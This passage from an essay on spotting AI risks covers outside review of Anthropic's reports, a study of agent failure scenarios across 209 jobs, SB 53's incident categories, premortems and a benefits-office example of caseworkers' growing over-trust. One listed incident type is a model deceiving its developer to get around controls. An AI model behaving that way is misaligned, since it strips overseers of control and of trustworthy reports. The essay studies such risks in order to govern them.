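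They worry that, after a bad report, a document that calls the risk unacceptable and then explains why the company is going ahead may not alarm people as a pause would have. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Its policy requires an outside review when a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. The company must also arrange a review, which may be private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The trust and the board both receive the reports. Beyond that, Anthropic says it will work towards regular outside review.

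Outside review has limits too, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR was free to disclose the removal, so readers know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

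Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some figures that need less interpretation. They cover how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The oversight measure is unusual because it concerns what people can still do, which a scale of AI ability leaves out. A decline in oversight could matter even if the models stayed the same.

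### Starting from people's jobs

Another way to find risks is to start with the work people do. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations, covering 209 jobs from nursing to finance. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate up to five ways that using an AI agent for each task could go wrong, which produced 8,356 scenarios. They then added real incidents and failures and sorted everything into 15 categories.

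The largest category, with 30.6% of the generated scenarios, was wrong actions by an agent, such as misreading a patient's data. The loss of workers' skills and judgement was second, with 21.3%. In 97% of the scenarios about lost skills, the AI was helping a worker rather than replacing one. Most of these scenarios described people who had stopped questioning the agent's output. A company might easily miss this accumulative risk, because keeping a person involved sounds like the safe choice.

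La Malfa and colleagues state that their percentages describe the scenarios and don't estimate how often anything happens, so they don't show that lost skills account for a fifth of the harm in real workplaces. They also instructed the model to consider how workers and agents interact, which would naturally produce scenarios about workers relying too much on agents.

Starting from single tasks also hides some risks. Only 34 of the 8,356 scenarios concerned the functioning of society, which La Malfa and colleagues attribute to their method. Gradual disempowerment would be hard to find this way because it isn't part of any single task that, say, an accountant does.

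Forty-five workers from ten occupations rated examples of the scenarios from their own jobs. They found them plausible (4.03 out of 5 on average) but only moderately original (2.96). In a separate test, 26 workers each sorted five risks using the new categories and two older lists. They found a suitable category at least 96% of the time with all three. With the broadest list, though, 52% of their answers went into one category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which does little to help anyone decide what to do about a risk.

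The sorting test is good evidence that specific categories are easier to work with, but weak evidence about whether they help people notice risks. The researchers gave the workers the risks, whereas an official usually has to think of the risk first.

### Reported failures and imagined ones

In principle, incident reports don't depend on categories chosen in advance. A doctor can report a strange illness after a vaccination without having predicted it. This is how monitoring after RotaShield's approval found a bowel problem that the vaccine's trials were too small to establish.

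The new state laws on AI are narrower than that. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California counts four kinds of incident:

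- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

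The duty to report therefore still starts from a list. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and lawyers could argue about whether it met the last definition. A slow rise in emotional reliance plainly would not qualify. Requiring reports of any serious harm, and letting officials classify them later, would catch more unexpected harms. It would also bring in many trivial reports and do little for gradual harms, because a worker who loses a skill over three years has no particular day on which to report it.

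People can imagine a failure in advance without a list or an accident to prompt them. In what the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem, team members suppose that their project has already failed and write down why. The evidence usually cited is an experiment in *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), in which people explained an event more fully when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less.

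The experiment examined the reasons people gave for an outcome, not whether those reasons were correct, so it doesn't support the claim, often made in popular accounts, that the method makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons. A premortem could produce a long list of unlikely causes, and a team whose members think alike may all overlook the same cause. Still, a premortem takes so little effort that even a modest benefit would justify it.

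### A benefits office with a good assistant

Loss of skill is a good risk for trying two of these methods together. In an example with invented figures, an office decides 100,000 disability claims a year. An AI assistant drafts each decision, and a caseworker approves or corrects it.

| Year | Drafts with a serious error | Errors that caseworkers catch | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
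| 1 | 4% | 75% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3% | 50% | 1,500 |
| 3 | 2% | 20% | 1,600 |

The assistant's error rate halves, but wrong decisions rise by 60% because caseworkers get used to good drafts and stop reading them closely. The assistant improves every year on a scale of ability, but stays a "consultant" throughout on the DeepMind scale of autonomy. Morris and colleagues list over-trust as a risk at that level, so an official who had read their table would know about the risk but not that it was growing. OpenAI's five levels do not include over-trust at all.

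An official who started from the job would ask who relies on each draft and what happens if that person stops checking. The office could measure this checking without knowing anything about the model. Every month, a supervisor could put 100 drafts with known errors into the queue, count how many the caseworkers correct, and remove the rest before they reach a claimant. The count would be about 75 in the first year and about 20 in the third.

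A premortem would add the causes. Suppose a manager asks ten caseworkers to imagine that, three years from now, a court has ordered the office to reopen 1,600 claims, and gives them ten minutes to write down what went wrong. One might write that the targets allow four minutes per claim. Another might write that the people who learned the work before the assistant arrived have retired, and that the new staff have never decided a claim from scratch. Those answers suggest having every caseworker decide some claims without a draft. They also raise another danger, that the office could not cope if the assistant failed for a week.

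### Too many risks to act on

A defender of stages could reply that all this makes an official's job harder. At one minute each, just reading La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios would take about 139 hours. An office with 100 days of staff time can give 20 days to each of five risks but only two days to each of 50, which may be too little to do anything useful about any of them. Dividing the list more finely also changes how much attention each risk gets, whether or not the division reflects the danger, as the research on partition dependence found.

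Longer lists can also weaken triggers. If each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, with four tests and about 87% with 40. A company that had to stop at every alarm would rarely be working, and its staff would soon start explaining alarms away. If it stopped only when most of the tests agreed, it might not stop for a single very dangerous ability. During the Three Mile Island accident, more than 100 alarms went off and were of little help to the operators.

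This is a strong argument against attaching a duty to every risk on a long list, but a weaker one against having the list. An office could spend half a day on each of the 50 risks (25 days in total), then divide the remaining 75 days among the five that looked worst. Only those five would need a trigger. Half a day might not be enough to recognize a harm that grows slowly, so the office would have to repeat the same measurements every year and compare the results.
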